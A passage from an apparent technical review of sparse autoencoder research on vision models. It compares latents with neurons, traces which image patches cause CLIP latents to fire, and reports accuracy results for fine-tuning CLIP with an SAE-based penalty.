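| Units removed | Celebrities, strict | Celebrities, relaxed | Birds, strict | Birds, relaxed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.8% | 77.8% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
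| Selected latents | 81.1% | 86.7% | 24.6% | 36.6% |
| Selected neurons | 78.9% | 80.6% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Random latents | 77.8% | 78.9% | 22.4% | 22.6% |

This is the most direct comparison with neurons in any of these studies, and the latents do better on both tasks. The gains under the strict criterion are small. The celebrity percentages are consistent with a group of 180 images, in which case 3.3 points would be six photographs. The SAE results also come from the best of several SAEs, while there is only one set of neurons. The gains under the relaxed criterion are more convincing, though 36.6% on birds is below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

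### What makes a latent fire

These tests all change a latent and observe the effect. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, instead ask which parts of the image cause a latent to fire. The patch where a latent is most active may not be the cause, because attention has already mixed information from across the image. In one image, a latent they call "Despair" was most active on a patch of floor, but the cause was spilled pills together with a frowning face.

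To find the cause of a latent's activation, they trace it back through the SAE and the encoder and score each input patch by its contribution. They check the scores with an insertion test, adding the original patches to a blank image in order of score. If the scores are right, the latent's activation should recover quickly. In a CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder, it recovered much faster than when they added patches in order of activation. Their preferred tracing method also outperformed three others, including plain gradients.

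They then inspected the first 100 latents in each layer by hand. Latents whose most active patches did not match the cause of their activation were rare before layer 9 but made up about 14% of the sample at layer 22, with a margin of error of about 7 points. This may partly explain why steering CLIP on only an object's patches often fails, since a latent's activation on those patches can depend on something outside them.

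The insertion test gives causal evidence only about how the input affects a latent. A latent can depend on spilled pills and a frown without affecting CLIP's final embedding.

### Fine-tuning CLIP with an SAE penalty

Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet makes it more accurate on ImageNet photographs but can make it less accurate on unusual images, such as artistic renditions of the same objects. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, May 2026) uses an SAE during fine-tuning to limit this loss of accuracy. The finished model runs without the SAE, as it does when latents are used to choose training examples to reduce hallucinations in LLaVA.

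They first train a TopK SAE on the original model's image representations and freeze it. Let Δr be the change in an image's representation during fine-tuning, and Δs the change in its latents. Apart from the usual classification loss, training minimises

$$\lambda_1\|\Delta r-W_{\text{dec}}\Delta s\|_2^2+\frac{\lambda_2}{p}\sum_{k\,\text{inactive before}}|s_k|$$

where p is the number of latents and $s_k$ the activation of latent k after fine-tuning. The left-hand term penalises changes that the dictionary can't express. The right-hand term penalises latents that were inactive on the image in the original model. Fine-tuning can still make an active latent stronger or weaker at no cost.

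They compared this with simpler penalties on the change in the representation. The L2 penalty is just $\|\Delta r\|_2^2$, and the PCA penalty keeps changes within a fixed set of directions found by principal component analysis. WiSE-FT, an earlier method, averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models. These are the accuracies for ViT-B/16, with the four shifted test sets in the middle columns:

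| Method | ImageNet | Renditions (R) | Hard photographs (A) | Sketches | New photographs (V2) | Average of the four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original CLIP | 68.3% | 77.7% | 50.0% | 48.3% | 61.9% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 71.3% | 44.5% | 49.1% | 71.7% | 59.1% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 78.7% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 72.8% | 64.4% |
| L2 penalty | 82.8% | 78.6% | 52.4% | 53.1% | 73.9% | 64.5% |
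| PCA penalty | 82.6% | 78.7% | 52.4% | 53.1% | 73.6% | 64.5% |
| SAE penalty | 82.9% | 78.5% | 52.6% | 53.4% | 73.9% | 64.6% |

Under distribution shift, the SAE penalty improves on ordinary fine-tuning by 5.5 points, and the L2 penalty improves on it by 5.4 without a dictionary. Most of the benefit therefore comes from keeping the representation close to the original, and Morelli and colleagues call the SAE's additional gain marginal. The SAE penalty did better on photographs from wildlife cameras at new locations, with an F1 score of 38.1 (standard deviation 1.6 across runs) against 34.7 for L2. On satellite images the two penalties tied at 42.8%.

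Morelli and colleagues argue that their method also makes fine-tuning easier to interpret. In one example, the original CLIP mistook a pirate ship for a schooner, and its schooner latent was more active than its pirate-ship latent. After fine-tuning, the pirate-ship latent was more active and CLIP classified the image correctly. This fits their explanation, but they did not change the pirate-ship latent to see whether the classification would change too.
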